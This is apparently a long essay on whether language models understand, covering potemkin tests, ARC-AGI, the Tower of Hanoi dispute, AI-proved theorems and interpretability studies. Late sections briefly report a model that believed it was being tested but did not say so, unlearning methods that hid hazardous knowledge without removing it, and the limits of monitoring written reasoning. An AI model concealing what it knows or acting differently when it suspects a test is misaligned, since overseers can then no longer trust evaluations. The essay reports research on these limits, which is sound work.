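The definition alone is then a keystone, because any person who gets it right must have the correct interpretation. But a model could have the interpretation in the last row, which no person has. That model would get the definition right and both poems wrong, and each poem would be a potemkin.

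An exam written for people is therefore a valid test of models if models can interpret a concept in the same ways as people and in no others. This answers Kosinski's dilemma about tests made for children. Such a test assumes that the test-taker goes wrong in particular ways, which may be true of children but false of machines.

### What the potemkin rates measure

Mancoridis and colleagues tested 7 models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, it then had to use that concept.

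| Task | Example | Potemkin rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Say whether two words are a slant rhyme | 0.55 | 27.5% |
| Generate | Invent a game with a strictly dominant strategy | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | Fill in the missing part of a haiku | 0.40 | 40% |

The potemkin rate is the share of wrong answers, except that the researchers doubled it for classifying. A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions gets half of them wrong, so doubling gives it a rate of 1. A critical blog post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objected that the doubling made the numbers look bigger. It then halved the rates for all three tasks, although those for generating and editing had never been doubled, so its 20 percent error rate for those two is too low. A second copy of the paper gives 0.44 as the overall rate for classifying, though the rates it lists for the seven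 models average 0.55.

Failure rates differed widely between subjects. When the models had to generate examples, they failed about 16 percent of the time on psychological biases, 40 percent on literary techniques and 71 percent on game theory. One game theory task asked for a 3 × 3 table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. A person who understands Pareto optimality could still make a mistake filling in such a table. When the models had to classify examples, they did worst on psychological biases, where they judged posts from a Reddit forum and the correct answer was the majority opinion of three psychologists.

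People labeled examples and graded answers for the study, but nobody gave them the test that the models took. This is a serious gap, because a potemkin is by definition a mistake that a person who had passed the keystone wouldn't make. Mancoridis and colleagues' only evidence that people wouldn't make the models' mistakes is a selection of examples that they think people would avoid. The blogger replies that students often memorize definitions they can't apply. If so, a definition isn't a keystone even for people, and some of the models' failures may be ordinary shallow learning. The blogger still guesses that people would make fewer mistakes than the models did. Researchers could check this by giving the tasks to people who had just defined the concepts correctly.

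Another experiment relied less on assumptions about people. The researchers asked nine models for five examples and five non-examples of each concept, then asked each model, in a separate query, whether its own items were examples. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32 percent of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons in writing before it answers, did so less than 2 percent of the time. Some models were therefore already quite consistent in 2025. But a model can be consistent and still be wrong, just as a person can consistently apply the mistaken belief that haikus follow a 5-8-5 pattern.

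### Consistent models that repeat mistakes

Nobody appears to have repeated the original test on 2026 models, but related studies have used newer models than the original did. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 491 concepts. Each model produced something with a required property and then judged whether its own output had that property. For example, it rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then tried to answer the new question. Models that could answer the original question sometimes got their own version wrong.

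Consistency varied a lot between models, and the more consistent models were not safer. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared models' consistency scores with how often each model repeated medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect consistency, a 0.2 higher score was associated with about 25 percent higher odds of repeating a mistake, even after they controlled for medical knowledge.

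The comparison covers only ten models, and within any one model, consistency on a concept didn't predict mistakes about it. The link also weakened substantially when the researchers left out a test of whether a model would endorse a right answer supported by incomplete reasoning. This may be because some models approve of most things they are shown. Such models would look consistent when checking their own work but would also miss what it left out. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated consistency from a tendency to approve.

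A tendency to answer no can also distort results. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, gave five models definitions from an international standard and incorrect versions made by removing a phrase or swapping words. Most models caught the incorrect versions but also rejected many of the originals. Claude Opus 4.6 instead often noticed a problem but accepted the definition anyway.

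Part of the problem may be the standard's definition of a hyperparameter as a variable that determines how a neural network is built and trained. Other kinds of machine learning have hyperparameters too, so a model that rejected this definition might have understood the term more accurately than the standard defines it.

Researchers have also compared what models say with what they do. In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026), seven weak models answered correctly 86 percent of the time on average when asked what a teammate knew. But most of them didn't reliably choose the right action, even when the prompt stated who knew what. More capable models did better when given that information, so the gap may partly reflect general ability. A similar gap between stating a norm and following it matters more directly for safety.

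Models can also succeed at a task without explaining it correctly. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) tested models on tuning software in two domains. In the domain where they could observe little of what affected the result, their actions succeeded 31 percentage points more often than their explanations were right. In the other, the gap was 30 points in favor of the explanations. Requiring models to explain what they do would therefore have missed real skill in the first domain and overestimated it in the second. With only two domains, it is hard to say how general the pattern is.

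### Puzzles that change the rules

A model that uses familiar concepts well may still fail when it meets something new. In Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?*, Keyon Vafa, who co-wrote the potemkin paper, describes a question that models can answer even though that exact question was presumably not in their training data. They can give the right order for stacking a marble, a beach ball and a stove pot on grass. Such examples are hard to interpret because nobody knows how similar the closest question in the data was.

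In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet created a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI, to reduce this problem. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The first grid in each pair might contain several shapes, and the second might keep only the largest one and turn it blue. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule, so remembering earlier ones doesn't help. An organization called ARC Prize keeps the test puzzles out of public view so that models are less likely to have seen them.

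ARC Prize has twice replaced the test with a harder one. The scores in this table come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Version | Released | Task | Results for people | Best AI score by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2019 | Grid puzzles | Two people scored 97% and 98% | 98.5% |
| 2 | March 2025 | Harder grid puzzles | At least two people solved each puzzle | 95.8% |
| 3 | March 2026 | Games without instructions | People could solve every game | 100% |

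*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organization's technical report, explains that between two and ten people attempted each puzzle in version 2. A puzzle qualified if two of them solved it, even if others failed, so the human results don't mean that a typical person scores 100 percent. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24 percent on this version.

The games in version 3 have no stated rules or goals. Players have to try things, discover what counts as winning, and use what they learned on harder levels. ARC Prize (2026) reported that the leading AI systems scored 0.26 percent at the launch in March. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 percent in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 reached 99.95 percent on September 2.

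Part of this rise came from how the models were connected to the games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 percent in July because the official software discarded its reasoning after every move. *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that OpenAI got much better results by keeping the reasoning and summarizing older material when it grew too long. ARC Prize defended the official software as a way to compare all companies' models fairly.

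Both arguments have some merit, and ARC Prize now publishes results for both setups. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's best score as 62.7 percent with the standard software and 99.9 percent with OpenAI's own tools. The standard setup shows how well a model chooses what to write down for later. OpenAI's setup is better evidence of whether a model can work out an unfamiliar game at all, and GPT-6 Astra clearly can.

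Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that even when AI systems won, they would need many more moves than people. But with OpenAI's tools, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of levels. That median excluded people who gave up on a level, which if anything made the human results look better. The model also invented a shorthand for recording where things were and what it planned to do. These results are strong evidence that models can do more than repeat solutions from their training data.

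The games still share a format, and anyone can play 25 of them online. A model that has practiced on similar games faces less novelty than someone who has never seen one. ARC Prize doesn't claim that GPT-6 is generally as capable as a person, because the games are smaller and more predictable than the real world. The organization is considering future tests of open-ended innovation and of whether AI systems can improve themselves.

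### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, started an argument about reasoning with their paper *The Illusion of Thinking*. They used old puzzles to test models that reason in writing before they answer. In one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so extra disks make the puzzle much longer without changing its rules.

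The models solved small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. As they approached that size, they also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method didn't prevent the collapse. The Apple team took this as evidence that the models couldn't generalize their reasoning to harder problems.

Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which credited Claude Opus as a co-author. Lawsen pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so no model could have passed them, and argued that long answers ran into output limits. The Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, for example, takes 32,767 moves. When Lawsen asked models for a short program to print the moves, they wrote one.

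Failures on the impossible puzzles aren't evidence against the models. The limit on output length explains less, because ten disks take only 1,023 moves and the models failed at sizes where they still had room to write more. Their success in writing a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi doesn't settle the matter either, since the puzzle is a standard programming exercise that they had surely seen many times.

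The two sides were partly measuring different abilities. Someone can know a method and still make a mistake when carrying out a thousand steps, as most people would without paper. The Apple results are good evidence that the models of early 2025 were unreliable over long sequences of steps, but much weaker evidence that they didn't understand the puzzle.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Somebody already knew the answers to all these tests, but in the last months of 2026, AI systems began to answer famous questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades. On September 8, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had worked for 88 hours to prove that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts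 on the fluid. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how prime numbers are distributed.

On December 2, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem. Roughly, the question was whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of the space into itself. Claude constructed an operator that doesn't, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

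A model can't have memorized the answer to an open problem. Computers checked the Navier–Stokes and invariant subspace proofs, so the systems couldn't have succeeded by fooling human judges or by imitating the wording of true statements. These results rule out the explanations that undermined many earlier successes. They show that AI systems can produce correct and important mathematics that was not in their training data.

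A proof can be new even if the ideas behind it are not. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI adopted its method for Navier–Stokes after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Even if Buckmaster is right, the agents had to find a proof that nobody had published. But if they built on someone else's approach, the proof is weaker evidence of original ideas than if they had developed the approach themselves.

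Skeptics can still apply other criteria. Chacón Sartori argues that success and a correct explanation are enough only if the system actually acted on that explanation. Mathematics comes unusually close to meeting this criterion, because a proof both establishes its conclusion and explains why it is true. Vafa wants evidence that models have a consistent picture of the world that they can use in unfamiliar conditions. Proving a theorem doesn't provide that evidence for anything outside mathematics.

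A proof is also little evidence that a model is reliable. An AI company can run thousands of agents and needs only one to succeed, because a checker can pick out the correct proof. A doctor who asks a model about a patient usually gets one answer and has no such checker.

### Inferring from one case to the next

Someone who does very well at one kind of puzzle will usually do reasonably well at a similar kind, but this is less reliably true of models. On the second version of ARC, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9 percent and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7 percent. Anyone who had seen only those results would have expected the two to do about equally well on the third version, but Sonnet scored 72.4 percent and Inkling scored 2.6 percent. ARC Prize doesn't list the setup behind each of these scores, so differences in setup may account for some of the gap.

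It is risky to approve a model for one job because it succeeded at another. Mancoridis and colleagues point out that a model that gets 95 percent on a random sample of exam questions should do about as well on another sample from the same exam. But its users mostly want it for other tasks. In the medical cases that Mancoridis and Hitzig examined, models often gave advice that was broadly right about how urgently a patient needed care but left out a warning or a necessary next step. A test that only asked them to explain the concept of triage would not have revealed these omissions.

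Inferring safety from a failure is just as risky. In July 2026, a company might have seen GPT-5.6 score 7.8 percent and concluded that it couldn't find its way around an unfamiliar computer system. But the model did much better when the software preserved its reasoning, and an attacker could set up the software that way too. A failed test is reassuring only if the testers have tried the tools, instructions and amount of computing that someone trying to make the model succeed would use.

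## Having an internal model of the subject

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses as well as a person but only looks up its replies. Its programmers have written out every sensible conversation that fits into, say, an hour. When someone types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It would pass any Turing test lasting up to an hour, but Block argued that its replies would show only the programmers' intelligence.

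Nobody could build this machine. Even if a conversation had only 100 words, and ten different words made sense at each point, the table would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. But Block's argument requires only that the machine is possible in principle. If it wouldn't understand anything, then right answers aren't enough for understanding, and it also matters how a system produces them. Block's conclusion is weaker than Searle's because it applies to only one kind of program, rather than all of them.

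A natural criterion to draw from this is that a system must have an internal model of its subject, meaning a structure that represents the subject's state or rules and that the system uses to produce its answers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a skeptical view that language models are real-world approximations of Block's machine. On this view, a model completes "The best pet is a" with "dog" because it has, in effect, counted which words tend to follow. Beckmann and Queloz think evidence from inside the networks has made this hard to believe.

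### Features, probes and interventions

For each token, each layer of a network produces a list of numbers called activations. Many researchers think networks represent concepts as directions in the space of these lists, and call each such direction a feature. The further a list lies along the "furry" direction, the more strongly the network is representing furriness. If the directions overlap slightly, a network can have more features than neurons, the units that produce the numbers. This is called superposition.

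Under superposition, one neuron may contribute to dozens of features. To separate them, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe the activations using only a few of its many units at a time. They hope each unit will correspond to one feature. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that this doesn't always work and that some units reflect statistical accidents.

Researchers who already know what they are looking for can use a probe, a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from the activations. They collect activations for many inputs, label each input by whether it has some property, and train the probe to predict the label. A linear probe calculates w · x + b, where x is the list of activations and training sets the weights w and the constant b. If the result is positive, the probe predicts that the input has the property. For example, if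 x = (2, 1), w = (1, −1) and b = −0.5, the result is 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the probe predicts that the property is present.

A successful probe shows that the information is in the network, but not that the network uses it. A mechanic can estimate how far a car has traveled from the wear on its tires, but no part of the car uses that wear to measure distance. A complicated probe might even compute the answer itself from information that the network never combined.

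To test whether a network uses the information, researchers change its internal state and check whether its output changes accordingly. They can amplify a feature, erase it, or copy activity from one run to another, as Sahin and colleagues did with the attention heads behind false-belief answers.

### Concepts: the Golden Gate Bridge

Beckmann and Queloz hold that understanding means grasping connections, and they distinguish three tiers. The lowest is having concepts, which connect the many ways the same thing can appear. Their main example is a feature that Anthropic researchers found in the model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, in images, and in descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF". Other bridges could activate it weakly, but it reached its highest levels only for the Golden Gate Bridge.

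The researchers then fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, Claude usually said that it didn't have one. With the feature amplified, it replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge," and described its beautiful orange color.

This shows that the feature can control what Claude writes about. However, ten times the maximum is far outside normal operation, and constantly writing about a bridge is not much like understanding it. The variety of inputs is better evidence against the lookup table, because a system that only counted which words occur together would not be expected to treat a photograph and a French sentence as being about the same thing.

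### States of the world: Othello

The middle tier is knowing the state of the world and how it changes. The best-known experiment uses the board game Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color. A disc that was black three moves ago may now be white, so you have to work through a game's list of moves to know what is on the board.

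In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. It learned to produce legal moves almost without error. The researchers had kept all games with a certain opening, about a quarter of all possible games, out of the training data. The model still produced legal moves in those games, so it couldn't have been repeating games it had memorized.

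The researchers trained probes to determine from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly. More complicated probes had error rates as low as 1.7 percent, but they might have computed part of the answer themselves instead of finding it in the activations. A second team, led by Neel Nanda, resolved this doubt by training linear probes to distinguish "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, so whether a disc belongs to the player about to move matters more than whether it is black. The new probes classified the squares almost perfectly.

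Both teams also changed the network's record of the board, for example by switching a disc's color or erasing the disc. The network then produced moves that were legal only on the altered board. A lookup table of games could not have done this, because the input moves had not changed.

Nanda's team found that the network seemed to rely less on this record in the last few moves, perhaps because simpler rules were good enough by then. Othello is a small game with complete information, so tracking its 64 squares doesn't show that a model can track anything as open-ended as a household or a war.

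### Principles: addition on a clock

The highest tier of understanding is having a general rule that covers many separate facts. Beckmann and Queloz illustrate it with grokking, in which a model that has been memorizing examples suddenly starts getting new ones right during training.

Nanda and colleagues studied grokking in a one-layer network that learned to add numbers that wrap around at 113, as hours on a clock wrap around at 12. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which wraps around to 13. The network soon got every training example right but did badly on sums it hadn't seen, as a lookup table would. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to almost 100 percent.

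When the researchers looked inside, they found that the network was turning numbers into angles and adding the angles. It represented a number a by the sine and cosine of 2πka/113, where k sets how many times the numbers wrap around the circle. It could then combine two numbers with school formulas such as cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B. Finally, it scored each possible answer c:

score = cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

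The right answer always scores 1. When k is 1, the neighboring answers score nearly as high, so the result is imprecise. A larger k separates the right answer from its neighbors but gives high scores to some wrong answers further away. The network solved this by adding up the scores for five values of k. This table shows the method for 55 + 71, with two values of k chosen for illustration.

| Possible answer | k = 1 | k = 20 | Total |
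|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (right) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 14 | 0.998 | 0.443 | 1.441 |
| 69 | −1.000 | 0.849 | −0.151 |

The researchers also switched off different parts of the network at various stages of training. They found that the general rule had formed while the network was still failing on new sums. A penalty on large weights, which rewards simpler solutions, then gradually removed the memorized answers, and accuracy on new sums shot up only at that stage.

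A pocket calculator also contains the rules of addition, but few people would say it understands them. According to Beckmann and Queloz, the network differs because it found a rule connecting the examples, which let it stop relying on the examples themselves. This does distinguish it from both the calculator and Block's table. But the network could do nothing except add, and it learned the rule only when the researchers included the penalty.

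### Incoherent models of the world

A network can produce legal moves without having a coherent internal model of the game. Keyon Vafa and colleagues developed tests for this coherence in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). When two lists of moves lead to the same position, the network should accept the same continuations after both, because the same moves are legal. It should also be able to distinguish lists that lead to different positions. These tests need only the network's outputs, so researchers can check whether an internal model is coherent without locating it inside the network.

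The results of these tests depend heavily on how many steps ahead are considered. Vafa's team applied the tests to networks trained on routes through a street map. A network trained on random routes scored 100 percent at treating equivalent routes alike when the team considered only the next step, but 50 percent when they considered longer continuations.

They also compared two Othello networks, one trained on computer-generated games and the other on championship games. Only the first had recovered the true rules of the game. When the researchers replaced a predicted move with another legal one, the first network still played almost perfectly, but the second failed immediately. Champions rarely make odd moves, so a network trained only on their games can probably predict their moves without learning what would happen after an odd one.

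Beckmann and Queloz note that, in Li's study, a network trained on championship games took more of the board into account than one trained on random games. They regard this as a sign that the championship network grasped how the parts of the board depend on one another. Vafa's tests complicate this argument, because they suggest that a network can take in more of the board and still have a worse model of the game.

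### Many partial methods at once

Ordinary arithmetic in large models looks less elegant than addition on a clock. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 uses several methods at the same time. One estimates that the answer is around 92, others work out its last digit, and together they give 95.

Even the Othello network uses many narrow rules. One updates its representation of certain squares only when a player moves to A4 and particular neighboring squares are occupied. Some neurons track how far the game has progressed and raise the probability of moves that are more common near the end, such as those at the edge. A critic could say that the "internal model" is just a convenient name for a large collection of such rules.

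Beckmann and Queloz accept this evidence but don't think it rules out understanding. They describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms, from memorized text and crude shortcuts to general rules, working in parallel. They think we should ask which mechanisms produce a particular answer, not whether the model as a whole understands.

Merullo and colleagues separated some of a model's mechanisms by removing weights that mattered for only a few inputs. The model became worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but it could still reason logically and answer questions about a text it had been given. This would be hard to explain if everything the model did came from one big lookup table.

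Because of this mixture, a bad mechanism can also override a good one. Researchers found a circuit that checks whether a conclusion follows logically from its premises, whatever they are about. But other parts of the model, which respond to how plausible the statements are, can override that circuit. As a result, the model was less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being "institutions" than one about apples being fruit.

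People take shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz reply that people can override them and look for a few principles that explain many facts, and that this is part of what makes a person's understanding trustworthy. Newer models may differ less from people in this respect, because they can check a first guess by reasoning in writing. Beckmann and Queloz also thought that models had trouble finding new rules after training, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-6 Astra's results on games without instructions. Their point about trust still holds, because a high score doesn't show whether a model used a general rule or a collection of shortcuts.

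### How much researchers could see by the end of 2026

To apply the criterion to a whole model, researchers would need to understand most of what happens inside it. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe the ambitious hope of reading a network like a computer program. One obstacle they identify is that a neuron can contribute to different features in different contexts. Another is that even with a perfect list of features, some connections between them would still be misleading, including strong ones between features that never occur together.

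In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the problem of neurons responding to unrelated things had been greatly exaggerated. He now thinks that a famous neuron in an image model, which seemed to respond to both cats and cars, responds to a V shape found in both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article. He estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, if positive and negative activations count separately. He calls this a working hypothesis.

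The same summary reports criticism from Chris Potts of Stanford, who considered the essay little more than a hunch, and from Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of how the best models work. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's. Someone could know the job of nearly every employee in a company and still have no idea how the company reached a decision.

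The number of neurons involved is part of the difficulty. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, found that neurons are sparse, meaning only a small share matter for any one token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) checked this on 23 open models. The largest Gemma 3 model needed 21.5 percent of its neurons, compared with 37.9 percent for the smallest, but about twenty times as many in total.

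Work at Anthropic supported part of Cammarata's case. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron adds "John" for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. But neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of the sampled cases or fewer. Each fact was usually spread over many neurons, most of which stood for something related to it.

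On December 3, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that fully explaining neural networks was no longer its main focus. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had moved toward work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was urgency, because newer models can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning, and people who monitor only what a model writes may miss more as a result. Google DeepMind's team had reported a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

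Some newer tools translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trained one model to describe a list of activations and another to reconstruct the list from the description. The training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truthful description, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. The descriptions helped them detect when Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

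These developments make it unlikely that anyone will soon be able to inspect all of a large model's workings and certify that it understands a subject. Researchers can still show that a model uses a particular structure for a particular task, as they did with Othello, but showing that a structure is missing is much harder. The first linear probes failed to find the Othello board because they looked for black and white discs, and researchers who stopped there might have concluded that the network had no simple record of the board. With commercial models, outsiders usually can't inspect the activations at all.

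Examining a model's internals can correct a conclusion drawn from its answers alone. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous information about cybersecurity. The models scored lower on questions about it, as they would if they had forgotten it. But most of the training methods tested appeared to have hidden the knowledge without removing it.

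## When changing a criterion is justified

People who are impressed by AI often accuse its critics of moving the goalposts, which means replacing a criterion once a machine has met it.

| Criterion | Proposed | Met | What critics said next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing for human in conversation | 1950 | 2025 | Interrogators mostly made small talk |
| Having an internal model | 1981 | 2023, for the game Othello | One small game shows little about anything larger |
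| Grounding | 1990 | Disputed | Correct answers may still be meaningless |
| Winning at *Jeopardy!* | 2010 | 2011 | Watson's mistakes were unlike a person's |
| Winograd schemas | 2010 | 2019 | Models often couldn't explain their answers |
| GLUE and SuperGLUE | 2018 and 2019 | 2019 and 2021 | Shortcuts helped, and no set of tasks is complete |
| ARC-AGI, three versions | 2019, 2025 and 2026 | All by November 2026 | The games are simpler than the real world |
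| False-belief stories, for language models | 2023 | 2023 | Small changes to the stories reversed the answers |
| Using a concept consistently | 2025 | 2025, by some models | Consistent models can repeat mistakes |
| Solving open problems in mathematics | No single proposal | 2026 | People can't read some of the proofs |

It took 75 years for a machine to pass the Turing test, but only about six months for one to pass the third version of ARC-AGI. Critics now have little time to object to a test before a machine passes it.

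### The charge

Deni Ellis Béchard made the charge in November 2025, in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. He starts from a friend's remark that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike, or even superhuman. The argument has five steps:

1. Before machines could do a certain task, people took it as a sign of intelligence.
2. A machine then did the task.
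3. People stopped taking it as a sign of intelligence, although they had learned nothing about the task except that a machine could do it.
4. This has happened repeatedly, with chess, Go, conversation and the bar exam.
5. So the changes come from a wish to reserve intelligence for humans, and the next criterion will go the same way.

To explain the motive in the last step, Béchard cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who has argued that people redraw the borders of "real intelligence" to keep humanity distinct. In *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, a 2024 talk, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson complained that people had moved the goalpost from chess to Go to the International Mathematical Olympiad, and he asked what the next one would be. He had bet Ernest Davis, who helped to design the Winograd schemas, $100 that AI would win gold at the Olympiad by 2026.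 Models have since reached the gold-medal standard.

The Turing test is a poor example of shifting standards. Béchard thinks such a shift explains why GPT-4.5's success in the test "barely made the news", but Levesque had proposed replacing it in 2010, years before that success. Pantsar observed in *Intelligence is not deception* (2025), which a journal accepted before GPT-4.5 passed, that earlier reports of programs passing had had little effect. Melanie Mitchell also told Communications of the ACM that people had taken the idea of the test "too literally".

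Chess is harder to judge. *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* (2024) doubts that anyone in 1974 would have said you could play chess without being intelligent. Kocijan and colleagues say that nobody thought chess was essential to an intelligent machine, since most people play it badly and are no less intelligent for that. But they wrote this 25 years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, and people's memories of what they used to think are unreliable. The charge that people changed their criterion also requires the same people to have held both views, so it doesn't apply if one person admired chess and another always thought it irrelevant.

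### What a machine's success can teach

The best defense of the critics rejects the third step, because a machine's success can reveal something new about the task:

1. A test is good evidence of an ability only if a system without the ability would probably fail.
2. Until a machine can do the task, people mostly judge this by how they do it themselves.
3. A machine that passes may have done the task in another way, without the ability.
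4. If it did, its success is weak evidence, and it is reasonable to ask for a better test.

Kocijan and colleagues say one of the main lessons of the Winograd schemas is that a program may not need the abilities people seem to use for a task. The designers had assumed that a program would need common sense to work out what a pronoun meant, because people seemed to use it. *The AI Progress Paradox* makes a similar point about GPT-4, which could use shallow reasoning and an enormous store of knowledge to do what had seemed to require deeper reasoning. Solving part of a problem can also reveal what the rest of it involves. After engineers had built cars that could drive under ordinary conditions, they still had to make them handle situations such as emergency workers closing off a street.

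Another argument for changing a criterion came up in a dispute over whether AI already has general intelligence. Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that it does. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they think it unfair to ask more of machines than of people, whom we judge by what they say and do. In a comment on that report, the philosopher Tim Maudlin replied that asking more is good use of evidence. Shoppers can usually tell at a glance that a piece of fruit is real, but a glance would no longer be enough if they knew that many people were making imitation fruit.

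Maudlin is right that it matters where an answer came from. But he also says language models prove that an unintelligent system can give good answers, which assumes what the two sides disagree about. The defense has the same weakness if critics conclude that a machine did the task in another way just because it may have, without evidence about that particular machine. Even with that evidence, an unusual method doesn't show that the ability is missing. The small network that turns numbers into angles can add, though its method is nothing like a schoolchild's.

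### Objections that came first

An objection is more convincing if someone made it before a machine passed the test, because it can't have been invented to dismiss the result. Kocijan and colleagues record several such objections to the Winograd schemas.

Béchard cites Hofstadter in support of the charge, but Hofstadter also supplied some of the best evidence against it. On February 5, 2011, eight years before any program passed, he predicted in an email to Davis that the challenge would inspire "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and do nothing to solve the problem of understanding. He wrote that Winograd's sentence was a great example, but only one type among thousands.

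Others had doubts too. In April 2011 Ed Hovy told Leora Morgenstern, another of the designers, that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve the challenge. Craig Boutilier heard her present it at a conference in 2012 and asked whether the designers would believe a system was intelligent just because it passed. In 2013 several researchers, including Charles Ortiz, suggested making systems explain their answers. Dan Weld argued at a 2015 workshop that researchers would find ways to game any narrow test without making real progress.

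This evidence is fairly strong because it comes from people whose own test had failed. But it is selective, since they were looking back for warnings that had come true, and they quote only Hofstadter's directly. Hofstadter was only partly right. He expected engineers to devise tricks for one narrow task, but the programs that succeeded were general language models with extra training on pronoun questions, and similar models were improving at many other tasks.

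### Three questions to ask about a revision

*Summits and Goalposts*, a 2026 essay, suggests a standard from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, by which a critic may change a criterion if the change leads to new predictions that could turn out to be wrong. Changes to scientific theories can be judged the same way. When astronomers found that Uranus wasn't moving as Newton's theory predicted, they proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, calculated where to look, and found Neptune. Earlier astronomers who put the Earth at the center of the universe kept adding small circles to the planets' paths. This accounted for what they had already seen but didn't help them predict anything new.

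The comparison isn't perfect, because astronomers could point a telescope at Neptune. Nguyen notes that people keep revising the meanings of "intelligence" and "understanding" as new systems appear, which they don't do with "mass" or "charge". A more modest version of the standard asks three questions about a revision:

- Did anyone make the objection before a machine passed the test?
- Does the objection name another way in which the machine could have passed?
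- Does it lead to a new test that the machine fails?

The answer to the first question can strengthen the case for a revision, but an objection raised late may still be right. The other two questions matter more, because researchers can check for a specific shortcut and see what happens when they remove it.

By these standards, revising the Winograd schemas was justified. The objections came early, word associations did reveal some of the answers, and models often failed to explain their choices when asked.

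But this was a judgment about the models of that time. In 2022 Kocijan and colleagues suggested testing whether a system could read a long document and answer questions in its own words, or carry out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Models now do both routinely. Success on Winograd schemas may still show nothing about common sense, but the claim that current models lack common sense needs newer evidence.

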